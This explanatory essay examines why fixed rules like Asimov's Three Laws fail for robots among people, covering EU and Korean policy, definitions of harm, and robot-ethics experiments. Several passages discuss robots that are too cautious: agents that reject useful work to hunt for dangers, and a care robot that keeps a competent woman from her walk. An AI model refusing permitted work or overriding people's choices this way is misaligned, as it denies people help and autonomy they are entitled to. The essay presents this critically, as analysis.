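# Why fixed rules for robot behaviour were judged inadequate for robots that live among people, and what was proposed instead

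## The Three Laws and the arrival of robots among people

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules of conduct that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov devised for the robots in his stories. All three first appeared together in his 1942 short story "Runaround". They have since become the popular model for making robots safe, in which people write a few general rules, rank them and build them into every machine. Many roboticists, lawyers and ethicists think this approach fails for robots that move about among people, and they have proposed alternatives. Their objections apply to fixed rules in general, of which Asimov's are the best known. Fixed rules here means rules of behaviour that people write in advance and that neither the robot nor its users revise while it operates.

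### The text and its order

The laws run as follows:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must do what human beings order it to do, unless an order would break the First Law.
3. A robot "must protect its own existence", so long as it can do so without breaking the First or Second Law.

The Three Laws are strictly ranked, so a lower law never outweighs a higher one, even when much is at stake under the lower law and little under the higher. A robot must therefore refuse an urgent order if carrying it out would bruise someone, and it must walk into a furnace if a person idly tells it to and nobody else would suffer.

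In the 1980s Asimov added a Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three and forbids a robot to harm humanity or stand by while humanity comes to harm. The First Law, which gives individual people the same protection, is then no longer absolute, because a robot may injure a person whenever it concludes that humanity will benefit. Asimov acknowledged the difficulty in his novel *Foundation and Earth* (1986), where the robot Daneel concedes that the Zeroth Law worked only in theory, because humanity is an abstraction and harm to it can't be estimated in the way an injury to a person can.

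Asimov wrote the laws for stories whose plots depended on the laws failing. In "Runaround" two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to keep their station habitable. They give the order casually, and Speedy's makers have strengthened its Third Law because it is an expensive model. The selenium pool lies in a dangerous spot, so Speedy approaches until the danger balances the order, retreats, approaches again, and ends up circling the pool. One of the engineers breaks the deadlock by walking out into the lethal heat. The danger to him triggers the First Law, and Speedy comes to rescue him.

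If the laws were strictly ranked, none of this could happen. Obeying an order ranks above self-protection, so Speedy would have gone straight to the pool. But the ranking does not hold even in this story, the first to set it out, because the laws have strengths that the robot's makers can increase and that can cancel each other out.

Asimov, however, considered the laws more than fiction. He later argued that they only put into words what people expect of any tool, which is that it should be safe to use, do its job and last. That is a serious argument for fixed rules of some sort, though it fits some kinds of rule much better than others.

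### Officials take up the laws

In March 2007, South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced that it would complete a Robot Ethics Charter within the year. TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007) reports that the plan covered the development of robots, ethical boundaries, the ethics of users, and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots. By May, a task force of twelve, including scientists, doctors and psychologists, was drafting the text. Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007) reports that the charter would protect people from harm and robots from abuse, and would probably follow Asimov's laws. The government expected every family to own a domestic robot by 2020 and planned to print the charter in elementary-school textbooks.

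These reports describe a draft, so they are evidence of what officials intended rather than what they enacted. But Hedlund and Persson (2024) state in *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that a revised charter of 2018 does not mention Asimov's laws, citing a 2019 publication by Choi and colleagues.

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, submitted a draft resolution on civil law for robots to the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. Delvaux (2016), in *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, held that until robots become self-aware, if they ever do, Asimov's laws apply to the people who design, produce and operate them, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. A footnote listed all four laws but gave the title of Asimov's story "Runaround" as "Runabout".

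The same committee had commissioned a study of the draft from Nathalie Nevejans, a legal scholar at the Université d'Artois, who wanted Asimov's laws left out. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) argued that Asimov kept the laws vague on purpose, to make the plots more interesting, so they cannot serve as legal principles whether or not a programmer can code them. She also objected that he addressed them to robots, so a legislature that applies them to designers has misread them.

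Her point about vagueness is the stronger of the two, but it proves less than she wanted. Legislatures often pass vague duties, such as "reasonable care", and leave courts to decide afterwards what they require. A robot in a corridor cannot consult a court, so vagueness is a more serious defect in a rule for robots than in a rule for their makers, and Delvaux's draft at least addressed the makers. Her point about the misreading is weaker because a legislature may use a sentence for a new purpose, whatever its author intended.

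The committee adopted the report in January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with two abstentions, according to *European Perspectives on an Emergent Law of Robotics*. The full Parliament adopted it on 16 February. The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), drops the clause about self-awareness, which Nevejans had also attacked. It keeps Asimov's laws and directs them at the designers, producers and operators of robots, including robots that learn for themselves.

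Most of the public argument was about the draft's request that the European Commission consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" with rights and obligations. Nevejans replied that a company can be a legal person because human beings act on its behalf. If a human being also acts on a robot's behalf, the new status is a fiction that achieves nothing; if nobody does, the law would be treating a machine without a will as an actor. She added that insurance would compensate victims better. The European Parliament kept electronic personhood as one option to study for the long run, removed the reference to rights, and stated that for the present responsibility must lie with a human. The philosopher Susan Anderson has separately objected that the Three Laws would wrong any robot that had moral standing, but her objection concerns what people owe to robots, not how robots should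 treat people.

Robohub's opinion piece *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) complained, with some justification, that headlines about personhood had drawn attention away from the most useful part of the package, a code of conduct for roboticists. The code, which the Parliament annexed to its resolution, is voluntary and treats humans as the responsible agents. One of its principles, that robots should not harm a human, restates the First Law as a professional obligation for researchers.

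### Out of the fenced cell

No industrial robot existed when Asimov wrote "Runaround". When industrial robots arrived in the 1960s, the typical one was an arm bolted to a factory floor. Factories came to put a fence around it, with a switch on the gate that cut the power when somebody went in. This arrangement enforced a fixed rule that the arm must not move while a person is within reach. The robot needed no judgement, or any notion of a person or an injury, because the fence kept people away, the switch stopped the arm if they entered, and engineers had planned its every movement beforehand.

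That kind of planning does not work outside the factory. Nevejans writes that engineers could no longer program a robot for every situation it would encounter, so they built machines with sensors that could anticipate some situations and adapt to them. This adaptability makes a robot useful in a hospital or a street, but it also makes the robot's behaviour harder to specify in advance. The European Parliament spoke of "a certain degree of unpredictability" in robots that learn from experience.

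A worker who enters a robot cell is trained and has a reason to be there. Human-robot coexistence, in which robots and people share the same space without fences, also involves pedestrians, hospital visitors and children on the stairs, none of whom chose to deal with a robot.

Researchers forecast in 2009 that humans and robots would live together in one society by 2030. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics. Service robots do useful work outside industrial production. Transport and logistics robots accounted for 117,500 of the professional sales. Hospitality robots, used mostly for guiding visitors, giving information and telepresence, ranked second, and professional cleaning robots ranked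 third. Sales of consumer robots, mostly household machines for the mass market, reached almost 34.2 million. The real numbers are probably higher, because the totals come from a sample of 238 suppliers and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry.

The International Federation of Robotics' *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*, which reports the 2024 figures, named indoor transport, away from public traffic, as the most important use in the transport category. Many of these machines work alongside warehouse or hospital staff and never encounter passers-by, so the transport figure is not a count of delivery robots on pavements.

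Humanoids are rarer than their publicity suggests. The International Federation of Robotics put worldwide sales of full-size models, those above 140 centimetres, at about 7,000 in 2025. They were meant for commercial and professional use, and most current applications are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. DCNews' Romanian news report *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga* explained in September 2026 that buyers acquired many of them to generate training data for AI models rather than to do a job. Carmakers that are testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten. DCNews also cites a Bank of America estimate of 90,000 deliveries in 2026, which would be about thirteen times the 2025 figure. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts about 5 million industrial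 robots in operation in factories in 2025, but that total built up over many years and is not directly comparable with a year's sales.

Robots have moved in among people in very large numbers, but the ones in homes are mostly simple. Mark Robert Anderson, in *75 years on, Asimov's 'Three Laws of Robotics' need updating*, doubts that a robotic vacuum cleaner needs the laws at all. Its makers set its single task in advance, and he finds it hard to imagine the machine harming a person or needing to obey orders. He is right about the orders but slightly underestimates the risk of harm, since a low machine moving around a flat can trip an elderly resident. Its makers can reduce that risk without a law against harm by making the machine light, slow and noisy.

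### Three things a robot rule can be

The vacuum cleaner example shows that the phrase "laws of robotics" is ambiguous. A rule can be an instruction the robot executes, a limit engineers build into it, or a duty that the law or a profession places on people.

Programmers, engineers and legislators can each try to stop a robot trolley that carries linen along a hospital corridor from hurting anyone. A programmer can instruct it to stop when its scanner registers an object within a metre ahead, but how well this works depends on the scanner's accuracy and the programmer's guess about what will turn up in the corridor. An engineer can fit a motor too weak to drive the trolley faster than a slow walk. This limit applies whatever the scanner registers, even when the trolley meets a patient on crutches whom nobody had anticipated, but it also applies when a nurse needs the trolley out of the way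 in a hurry. A legislator can impose a duty on the maker or the hospital. The European Parliament proposed several such measures: a register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance for some types, and a "black box" that records what the machine did and the logic behind its decisions.

Much of the appeal of Asimov's laws comes from combining a limit with an instruction. They work as a limit because no robot in the main run of his stories can bypass them, and as a very general instruction because each robot has to work out for itself what counts as harm. Engineers cannot simply build that combination. The weak motor is dependable because it leaves the trolley nothing to interpret, but a rule against "harm" leaves nearly everything to interpretation. Asimov's defence of the laws as principles of tool design has the same difficulty. The handle of a hammer and the breaker that cuts the current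 before it can kill are good examples of safety fixed in advance, but both are limits, so they do not support the idea that a machine could follow a sentence about injury.

Officials also mixed rules for robots with rules for people. A ministry official told Reuters in 2007 that the Korean code was for robots, their users and their manufacturers. The European Parliament separated the two more clearly, dropping the laws as instructions for robots but keeping them as duties for people.

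Duties assigned to people can also need revision. Hedlund and Persson rewrote all four laws as responsibilities of AI developers and tested them on a recommender algorithm, the software that chooses what people see online. They soon found a problem with the Second Law, which required the developer to ensure that the algorithm obeys humans but did not specify which ones, so it included hackers. They changed the wording to "authorised humans", borrowing from Robin Murphy and David Woods, who had proposed replacement laws in 2009 that put the responsibility on people. Hedlund and Persson could easily correct the rule before any harm had occurred, whereas a robot with the same gap in its instructions would encounter it when people were already present.

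It is unclear which of these rules people can fix in advance, for encounters they have not foreseen and bystanders they will never meet. The Parliament's Charter on Robotics, annexed to the 2017 resolution, calls for a framework that allows adjustments "on a case-by-case basis" and, in the same sentence, for decisions that follow "a pre-set hierarchy of values". These demands are compatible only if the people who set the hierarchy had something like the case in mind.

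## What a robot must recognise before it can follow a rule

Even when a rule is fixed in advance, someone has to decide whether it applies in each case. Asimov's First Law leaves that decision to the robot. To avoid injuring a human being, or letting one come to harm through inaction, a robot has to work out which things around it are human, what would harm them, and what will happen to them if it moves or stays still. It also has to work out whether it should act to prevent that harm. A robot trolley that took the law literally would never deliver its linen, because someone is always coming to harm somewhere.

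### The First Law in a grid of tiles

Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, implemented the law in software to find out what a programmer would have to supply. The simulation used a grid of 15 by 15 tiles, some of them lava. A simulated human walked to a goal by the shortest route, even if it crossed lava, and a simulated robot with its own goal moved at the same speed. Before every step, the robot predicted what would happen to the human. If it judged the human to be in danger, it abandoned its route and moved to block the human's path.

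The programmers had to define each part of the law. A human was any object that the program labelled as one. Injuring a human meant moving onto its tile, letting it come to harm meant letting it step onto lava, and inaction meant making no attempt to stop it. These definitions work in a world that contains only what a programmer put there. The grid world was modelled on an earlier experiment by Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield, which used physical robots but took a similar shortcut. One small humanoid robot protected another that stood in for the person, and four overhead cameras supplied the positions of both.

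Predicting danger was harder because the robot did not know where the human was going, only which way it faced and how close it was to the lava. Since a human could zigzag into lava without ever facing it, the programmers added a danger threshold, a distance from the lava within which the robot treated the human as endangered. When they moved the human's goal so that the human's path passed close to the lava without crossing it, the robot still tried to stop the human. A shorter distance would reduce such interference but leave less time for a real rescue. Better prediction would not remove both errors either, because a person can still change her mind after the robot has read her intentions correctly.

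Asimov's First Law is absolute and makes no allowance for probability, which is awkward because a robot with a 90% chance of a successful rescue has done well by most standards. Alvarez and colleagues ask whether a robot that tried to prevent harm and failed has obeyed the law or broken it, and how much effort would have been enough. Asimov's wording does not answer either question.

They also point out that a robot could comply with the First Law by never letting its owner leave the house. Ordering it to stand aside would not help, because the robot would ignore any order it judged to conflict with that law. To fix this, the programmers would have to count a loss of autonomy as a harm, and perhaps losses of privacy and fairness too. But the same act can feel like help to one person and an intrusion to another, so users would have to set part of the definition of harm themselves, and the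 law would lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

The simulation is crude, and its makers call their contribution modest. Its crudeness is still useful in one respect, because it shows that the program could misjudge the human even when it knew the position of every tile.

### Open texture

Lawyers had trouble applying general words long before anyone had to define them for a robot. In a 1957 lecture, published the next year, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park, an example he used again in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The rule clearly forbids a family car, but people can disagree about whether it forbids a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car, and a better dictionary would not settle the disagreement. A general word has a core of settled cases and a fringe of cases in which nobody has decided beforehand whether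 it applies. Hart called this property open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

In Hart's view, even careful drafters face this problem, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. The people who wrote the park rule had cars in mind and wanted some peace, but they never weighed that peace against a child's pleasure in a toy car. Whoever applies the rule to a toy car must therefore choose between those interests as well as interpret the word "vehicle".

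Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher who replied to Hart in 1958, thought that even the core cases were less certain than they looked. He asked about veterans who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet someone who knows the purpose of the rule against vehicles in the park would hesitate to apply it. Surgery creates the same difficulty for the First Law, because cutting a person open is a clear case of injury and a surgical robot has to do it.

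Three researchers in Taiwan, Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun, applied the idea to robots with some autonomy that would help people with everyday tasks in *Toward the Human–Robot Co-Existence Society* (2009). They used "open-texture risk" to mean the danger from unpredictable interactions in unstructured environments, which are places that nobody has arranged to suit the robot. Ordinary speech is one source of this risk, because what a speaker means by a word varies with the circumstances.

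Weng, Chen and Sun doubted that the Three Laws could be a suitable foundation for robot safety. Like Nevejans later, they objected that Asimov wrote the laws for stories. They also thought that laws in human language are too ambiguous to show what developers, owners and governments are each responsible for. They proposed instead "safety intelligence", a set of restrictions built into a robot's software solely to keep its behaviour within safe limits. Programmers would write the restrictions in code, which the researchers called legal machine language, so the robot would not have to interpret a sentence about harm. A legal framework would govern how people use robots and what code the robots run. It would also give robots a status between living things and ordinary property, to make it simpler to assign responsibility after an accident.

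Code removes one kind of ambiguity. A robot linen trolley programmed to stop for any object within a metre has no sentence to interpret. But its programmer had to choose that distance, and decide whether a swaying curtain should count as an object, before she had seen the corridor. Legal machine language therefore moves the interpretation from the robot to the programmer. This is an improvement because other people can inspect and challenge her choices before anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't help with the cases she failed to imagine.

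### Attempts to define harm

A precise definition of harm would leave fewer cases undecided, and researchers have been trying to write one for more than thirty years. Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) starts with orders that a machine carries out too literally. A construction robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent told to free disk space deletes the only copies of someone's important files.

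Weld and Etzioni gave the planner, the part of a program that works out a sequence of actions, two kinds of constraint instead of a general definition of harm. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition *C* that no step may make false, so if *C* holds in the initial state *W*₀, it must hold in every later state, *W*₁ to *W*ₙ. A "restore" constraint requires only that *C* hold again in the final state *W*ₙ, and it is waived if the user's goal is incompatible with *C*. An agent must therefore refuse an order that it can carry out only by breaching a dont-disturb constraint, but it may leave a restore constraint unmet if the order requires it.

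Suppose a dont-disturb constraint protects every file without a backup, and the planner is considering deleting one. It can back the file up first, or drop the deletion and look for another way to free the space. The check takes little computation, and it works because a person has already told the agent what must not happen. It also depends on the agent knowing the initial state completely and correctly, on every action having predictable effects, and on nobody else changing anything. None of these assumptions holds in a hospital corridor.

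Weld and Etzioni recognised these limits and were especially doubtful about the inaction clause. An agent required to prevent other people's mistakes would not know what they were trying to do, so it might tidy up while they were still working. It might also reject useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. Weld and Etzioni expected users to find such vigilance extremely annoying.

Later researchers tried to define harm. According to *Counterfactual harm* (2022), the most widely accepted definition is that an action harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. But philosophers have produced many awkward examples, and Beckers, Chockler and Halpern observed in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) that no existing definition could deal with them all. Some philosophers had suggested giving up the notion of harm. Beckers and his co-authors offered a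 definition that uses a model of causes and effects and a default utility, a number for how well off the person would normally be.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes ways to verify the safety of AI systems against a formal specification, states the definition of harm using utilities between 0 and 1. An event causes harm if the outcome is worse than the default and the event caused it instead of a better outcome that some alternative event would have produced. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) defines the amount of harm as roughly the difference between the default utility and the actual one.

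In an invented example, a care-home resident's normal utility is 0.8, and a bad fall would reduce it to 0.3. A robot that knocks her stick away and makes her fall, when it could have gone round her, has done 0.5 of harm. Now suppose she trips on a rug, and a robot that could have caught her stays where it is. Her utility is again 0.3. If catching residents is normal in this home, the default is still 0.8, and the second robot has harmed her as much as the first. If the default is instead what would happen without a robot, it is 0.3, and the second robot has done no harm.

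Whether inaction counts as harmful depends entirely on the default, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* treats as context-dependent and given in advance. The old argument about whether inaction can be harmful has become an argument about what number to use as the default. This change is still useful because people can see exactly what they disagree about.

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) puts the First Law into mathematical form. It describes an agent whose only preference is to keep another agent from harm, which is represented as negative well-being. Designers would make the first agent prefer futures in which low harm is more probable than high harm. If several people are present, harm becomes a list of values, one for each person. The formula becomes Asimov's law only when somebody specifies that the agents to protect are the humans in the environment.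 A robot that used it would still need another way to find those humans and estimate each one's well-being.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a working robot for which Vanderelst and Winfield coded any state that broke one of the Three Laws as "a significant negative utility", with the largest penalty for the First Law and the smallest for the Third. When the robot predicted a violation, it interrupted its plans and looked for new goals that would keep the penalty down. The survey calls the robot's ethics extremely fragile because its choices depended on how carefully the programmers had set the values.

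*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies ISO 12100, an international standard for the safety of machinery, to robots that language models control. The standard distinguishes between hazards, hazardous situations and harm. A hot surface is a hazard, a person close enough to touch it is in a hazardous situation, and the burn that may follow is the harm. A robot can check whether someone is within reach of a hot surface far more easily than it can apply the word "harm" by itself. But the standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and people still have to decide which risks are acceptable.

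Researchers also want robots to avoid a growing range of harms. The same work lists psychological hazards beside physical ones, and *Humanoid Factors* (2026) adds social disruption and loss of trust. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) includes a revised rule that forbids physical, psychological and emotional harm, with physical harm taking precedence. Asimov's wording, which *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reproduces among its hand-written lists of rules for robots, does not specify which of these harms it covers. The additions make sense because a robot can frighten or humiliate someone without touching them. But it is much easier to detect a blow with a camera than a humiliation, so the broader rules are harder to apply.

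### Which harms are the robot's business

In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) consider robots in health care, where staff already work under a principle of nonmaleficence, or "do no harm". They argue that a doctor who hands a task to a robot must have reason to believe the robot will respect her obligations, because otherwise she could escape a duty by delegating it.

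Nonmaleficence is narrower than Asimov's First Law. It forbids directly causing harm, even to save several other people, and treats allowing harm as less serious. Medical ethics places the duty to give aid under a separate principle, beneficence, and Hutler and colleagues note that Asimov's law does not clearly distinguish the two principles.

Even the narrower principle needs a "sphere of responsibility", the range of harms that the robot counts as causing. A care robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing a fall on the floor above, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can perceive the accident. The sphere also includes some omissions. A surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient counts as causing the infection that follows, because removing the sponge was part of its job. The boundary depends on the robot's task, abilities and surroundings,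 so designers will find it hard to draw in advance.

This gives some support to fixed rules of a limited kind. A hospital can list each robot's tasks, and that list is a much more reliable guide to which omissions matter than a general duty to prevent harm. The list will have gaps, but the robot does not have to treat every misfortune in the building as its responsibility.

Within its sphere, the robot has to know which effects on people are harmful. Hutler and colleagues propose a "harm ontology", a systematic catalogue of the ways people can get hurt. One of these researchers is developing it as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Computer vision identifies the objects and people in a scene, and the graph connects the objects' properties with those people's vulnerabilities. The danger then depends on both the object and the person. For example, a toddler may swallow a marble,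 while her grandmother is at risk only if she steps on it.

Their examples show how much a robot would need to know. They think a robotic vacuum cleaner that bumps into a woman's toe has inconvenienced her but not harmed her, whereas a supermarket cleaning robot that knocks away an elderly person's cane may cause serious injury. But by their own account of danger, whether the bump is harmful should depend on the woman. If she has diabetes and poor circulation in her feet, it could be serious, and the robot cannot learn her medical history from a camera.

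A surgical robot must treat the planned incision as acceptable and a nicked artery as unacceptable, although both are cuts. Hutler and colleagues first describe the incision as an acceptable harm and then write that the robot must recognise that it is no harm at all. The choice between these descriptions matters to anyone who wants an absolute rule. A rule that forbids all harm cannot permit acceptable harm, so its defenders have to write every exception into the definition of "harm". Applying that definition then requires most of the judgement that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

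The philosopher Tom Sorell, writing in The Conversation 75 years after "Runaround" appeared, describes a case in which the person at risk understands the danger. An older woman wants to take a steep walk. Falls are an everyday hazard after the age of 65, and she may reasonably prefer the after-effects of a fall to constant monitoring. If her robot's purpose is to help her live independently, it should let her go, but the First Law forbids this because the robot would be allowing her to come to harm. Sorell thinks that everyone, including robots and relatives, should respect a competent adult's decision so long as only minor injury results. In his view, this means they should neither stop her nor inform on her.

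Even if the robot in this example clearly sees the slope, the loose stones and the woman's unsteady steps, it gets the case wrong because the law ranks her safety above her choice.

A defender of fixed rules can fairly reply that Sorell has only shown that Asimov picked a bad rule, and that a better one would tell the robot to defer to competent adults when the likely injury is minor. A doctor could assess the woman's competence beforehand and give the robot the result, and the rule would probably handle most walks. But the same slope can cause a bruise or a broken hip, so the robot would have to forecast the injury before it knew whether the rule applied. "Competent" and "minor" also have an open texture.

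It is not clear what the robot should do after letting her go. Hutler and colleagues agree that it may not be responsible for the risks a competent adult takes, but they think it may be responsible for reporting facts that raise valid concerns about a patient's mental health. On Sorell's view, telling her daughter about the walk would be disrespectful. The woman, her daughter and the doctor may know the same facts and still disagree about whether an unusual walk is a choice or a symptom.

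### What better perception can settle

In 2009, critics could dismiss the First Law on the simpler grounds that robots could not infallibly recognise humans, perceive their intentions or interpret a scene in context. Commercial security systems still had difficulty recognising the face of a person standing in a fixed position. Many robots that supposedly recognised people relied on detecting heat and motion, which worked only in constrained settings.

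Much of that description is now out of date. Models trained on large collections of images and text can name the objects in a room and describe what people are doing there. Researchers have moved on to harder tests, which a machine that found people by their body heat could not have attempted. *LEASH* (2026), which includes trials on a physical robot, counts it as a failure if the robot tries to grasp an object that is hazardous for its task, even if it stops later. In other trials, the robot fails if it carries something along a path that overlaps a protected object or area, whether or not anything breaks.

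The objection that recognition is fallible still stands. The safety checks in *LEASH* produce scores, for which the researchers set thresholds of 0.5 in two checks and 0.3 in the third. Setting such a threshold means trading false alarms against missed dangers, as the programmers of the grid world did with their lava. A robot arm at a table also has a far simpler scene to interpret than a robot in a crowded hospital entrance, so good results with the arm would be weak evidence about the hospital robot.

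But infallibility is too strict a standard. Nurses misread situations too, yet they can follow a rule against harming patients. Designers need a known rate of error and a safe response when the robot is unsure. Meeting that standard for recognising humans looks like a hard but ordinary engineering problem, at least when nobody is trying to deceive the robot. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recalls from Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* that a criminal can divide a crime into tasks for several robots, so that none of them sees its part in the harm. Better cameras would not prevent this, nor would they help a robot that has the wrong definition of "human".

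Intentions are harder to recognise. A robot that could read gaze and gait well would have made fewer needless rescues of the simulated human, but it could not have detected a decision a person had not yet made.

Disputes about meaning are a separate problem, and *LEASH* contains an example. It gives the same label, "HARM", to a run in which the robot's arm bangs into the table and to one in which the arm is about to hit someone. The researchers chose not to separate actual from potential harm because that would require judging how close each run came to real damage, which they considered subjective and likely to produce inconsistent labels. A person who labels a run already knows how it ended, so a sharper image would not remove the inconsistency. The single label makes sense for scoring an experiment, but it would be a poor guide for a robot that had to choose between hitting a patient and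 hitting a table.

A language model might instead predict what most people would call harm, since its training data contain so many of their opinions. This would probably work better than any of the formal definitions in clear cases and in many doubtful ones. But some people will still disagree about what counts as harm even when they have all the facts. In those cases, a robot that follows the majority takes a side, and the woman who wants to go for her steep walk may have good reason to object.

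## What happens when rules conflict

Even if people agreed on what counts as harm, and a robot could recognise it in time, the robot would still need a way to choose when one law required what another forbade. Asimov's ranking of the laws provides one, and it is exact enough to write as code.

### Choosing by ranked laws

The robot lists the actions open to it and predicts the outcome of each. It then scores every action under each law, with 0 for no breach and higher numbers for worse breaches. It keeps only the actions with the lowest score under the First Law. If several remain, it compares them under the Second Law, and then under the Third if there is still a tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic choice because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

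In symbols, let *A*₀ be the set of available actions and *h*ₖ(*a*) the predicted breach of law *k* by action *a*. Then for *k* = 1, 2 and 3:

*A*ₖ = { *a* ∈ *A*ₖ₋₁ : *h*ₖ(*a*) ≤ *h*ₖ(*b*) for every *b* ∈ *A*ₖ₋₁ }

The robot may take any action in *A*₃.

Suppose a nurse has told a robot linen trolley to bring sheets to a ward at once, but a visitor is standing in its way. The trolley could take an empty staircase instead, but the fall would wreck it. The scores in this example are invented.

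| Action | First Law: harm to the visitor | Second Law: disobedience | Third Law: damage to the trolley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the visitor to move | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Take the stairs | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The First Law rules out driving straight on, so *A*₁ contains waiting and the stairs. The Second Law rules out waiting, because the nurse said "at once". Only the stairs are left, so the trolley takes them and wrecks itself to spare the nurse a short delay. A robot that added up the scores in each row would get totals of 4, 1 and 10 and would wait, as most hospitals would surely prefer. The outcome depends as much on the scoring as on the ranking of the laws. If a short delay counted as no breach, waiting and the stairs would tie under the Second Law, and the Third Law would select waiting.

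Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, wrote a filter of this kind that ranks the parties affected by an action instead of laws. Their program first selects the actions with the best outcome for humans, then narrows these to the ones with the best outcome for the robot. They admit that this is too simple for many situations. For example, a robot might reasonably move a little too close to a person if that were the only way to avoid being destroyed, but their program cannot express this.

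### A robot that heads others off from a hole

The program was a cleaned-up version of one that had already run on real machines. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) wanted a robot that would sometimes risk its own safety to protect another. They started from a thought experiment in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. In *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (2015), they score each outcome from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous). If the robot stands still or turns left, it scores 0 and the person falls in and scores 10. If it goes straight ahead, both fall in and score 10. If it turns right, it bumps into the person at low speed and both score 4.

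Under its rule, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself if the person is equally safe whatever it does. Otherwise, it picks the action with the least bad outcome for the person, which here is the collision.

Asimov's ranking does not produce this answer by itself. The First Law forbids both injuring a person and letting a person come to harm, so every action available to the robot breaches one of two clauses with the same rank. The designers resolved the conflict by scoring both kinds of harm on one scale, where 4 is less than 10. That is sensible, but it turns a prohibition into a comparison of consequences. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom Winfield quotes in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), thought the robot could therefore be said to respond to one kind of moral consideration, which is a weaker claim than saying it chooses the right action all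 things considered.

The robot predicted outcomes by running a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which its makers called a consequence engine. According to *Experiments in artificial culture*, the engine typically simulated about 30 possible actions, each 10 seconds ahead, and repeated the cycle every half-second.

The experiment used e-pucks, which are small, simple mobile robots. One had the consequence engine, and another stood in for the human. The experimenters gave the first robot the position of a virtual hole, which the stand-in could not detect and drove straight towards. The first robot drove into the stand-in's path, and the stand-in's own collision avoidance turned it away from the hole. Winfield (2014) reports in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* that this worked in every run.

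The team then added a second stand-in, so that two "humans" approached the hole at about the same time. They gave the robot no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule and partly because they wanted to test an evenly balanced dilemma. In 33 runs, the robot saved one stand-in 16 times and both 3 times. In the other 14 runs it saved neither, although it had time to save one. Videos showed that it would start towards one stand-in, detect the other, turn towards that one, and run out of time.

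Asimov's robot Speedy circled the selenium pool because two conflicting laws influenced it about equally. The e-puck faced conflicting demands from a single law. Like Speedy, it weighed these demands against each other instead of ranking them strictly. Dennis and colleagues explain that its controller computed a weighted sum of how close an action would bring the robot to its goal and to the "humans", and of the danger to the robot and to them. The designers chose weights large enough to make the sum behave like a ranking.

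### The humanoid version

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to humanoid robots and added obedience. They placed two NAO robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two marked locations, A and B, and designated one location as dangerous. One robot played the human and could tell the other, its protector, to go to either place. The "human" walked at about 3 centimetres a second and the protector at about 8, so the protector could easily intercept it.

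The e-puck had evaluated every action on a grid laid over its surroundings, whereas the humanoid sampled a few, a difference that *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) points out. About once a second the humanoid guessed from the other robot's gaze which location it was heading for. It then considered at most five destinations for itself: A, B and three points along the other robot's predicted path. For each one it estimated the other robot's safety as

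1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))),

where *d* is that robot's predicted final distance from the danger in metres. The value is about 0.08 at the danger itself, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and above 0.9 at half a metre.

If the other robot's safety value was 0.75 or less, the humanoid used that value as the destination's score. Above 0.75, which corresponds to about 36 centimetres, the humanoid ignored further differences in the other robot's safety and scored the destination by its own safety and by whether it would be following an order, giving more weight to obedience. It changed course only if the best destination beat the next best by at least 0.2, so that measurement noise would not make it switch needlessly.

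Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments to test the ranking of the laws and plotted five trials of each. They used the same code throughout and varied only the robots' goals, the orders and the location of the danger.

- With nobody at risk and no order, the humanoid abandoned its dangerous destination for the safe one.
- When the other robot ordered it to the dangerous place, it went.
- When the other robot walked towards danger, the humanoid intercepted it, although this brought the humanoid closer to the danger than the robot it was protecting.
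- When it also had an order to go elsewhere, it intercepted the other robot first and then carried out the order.

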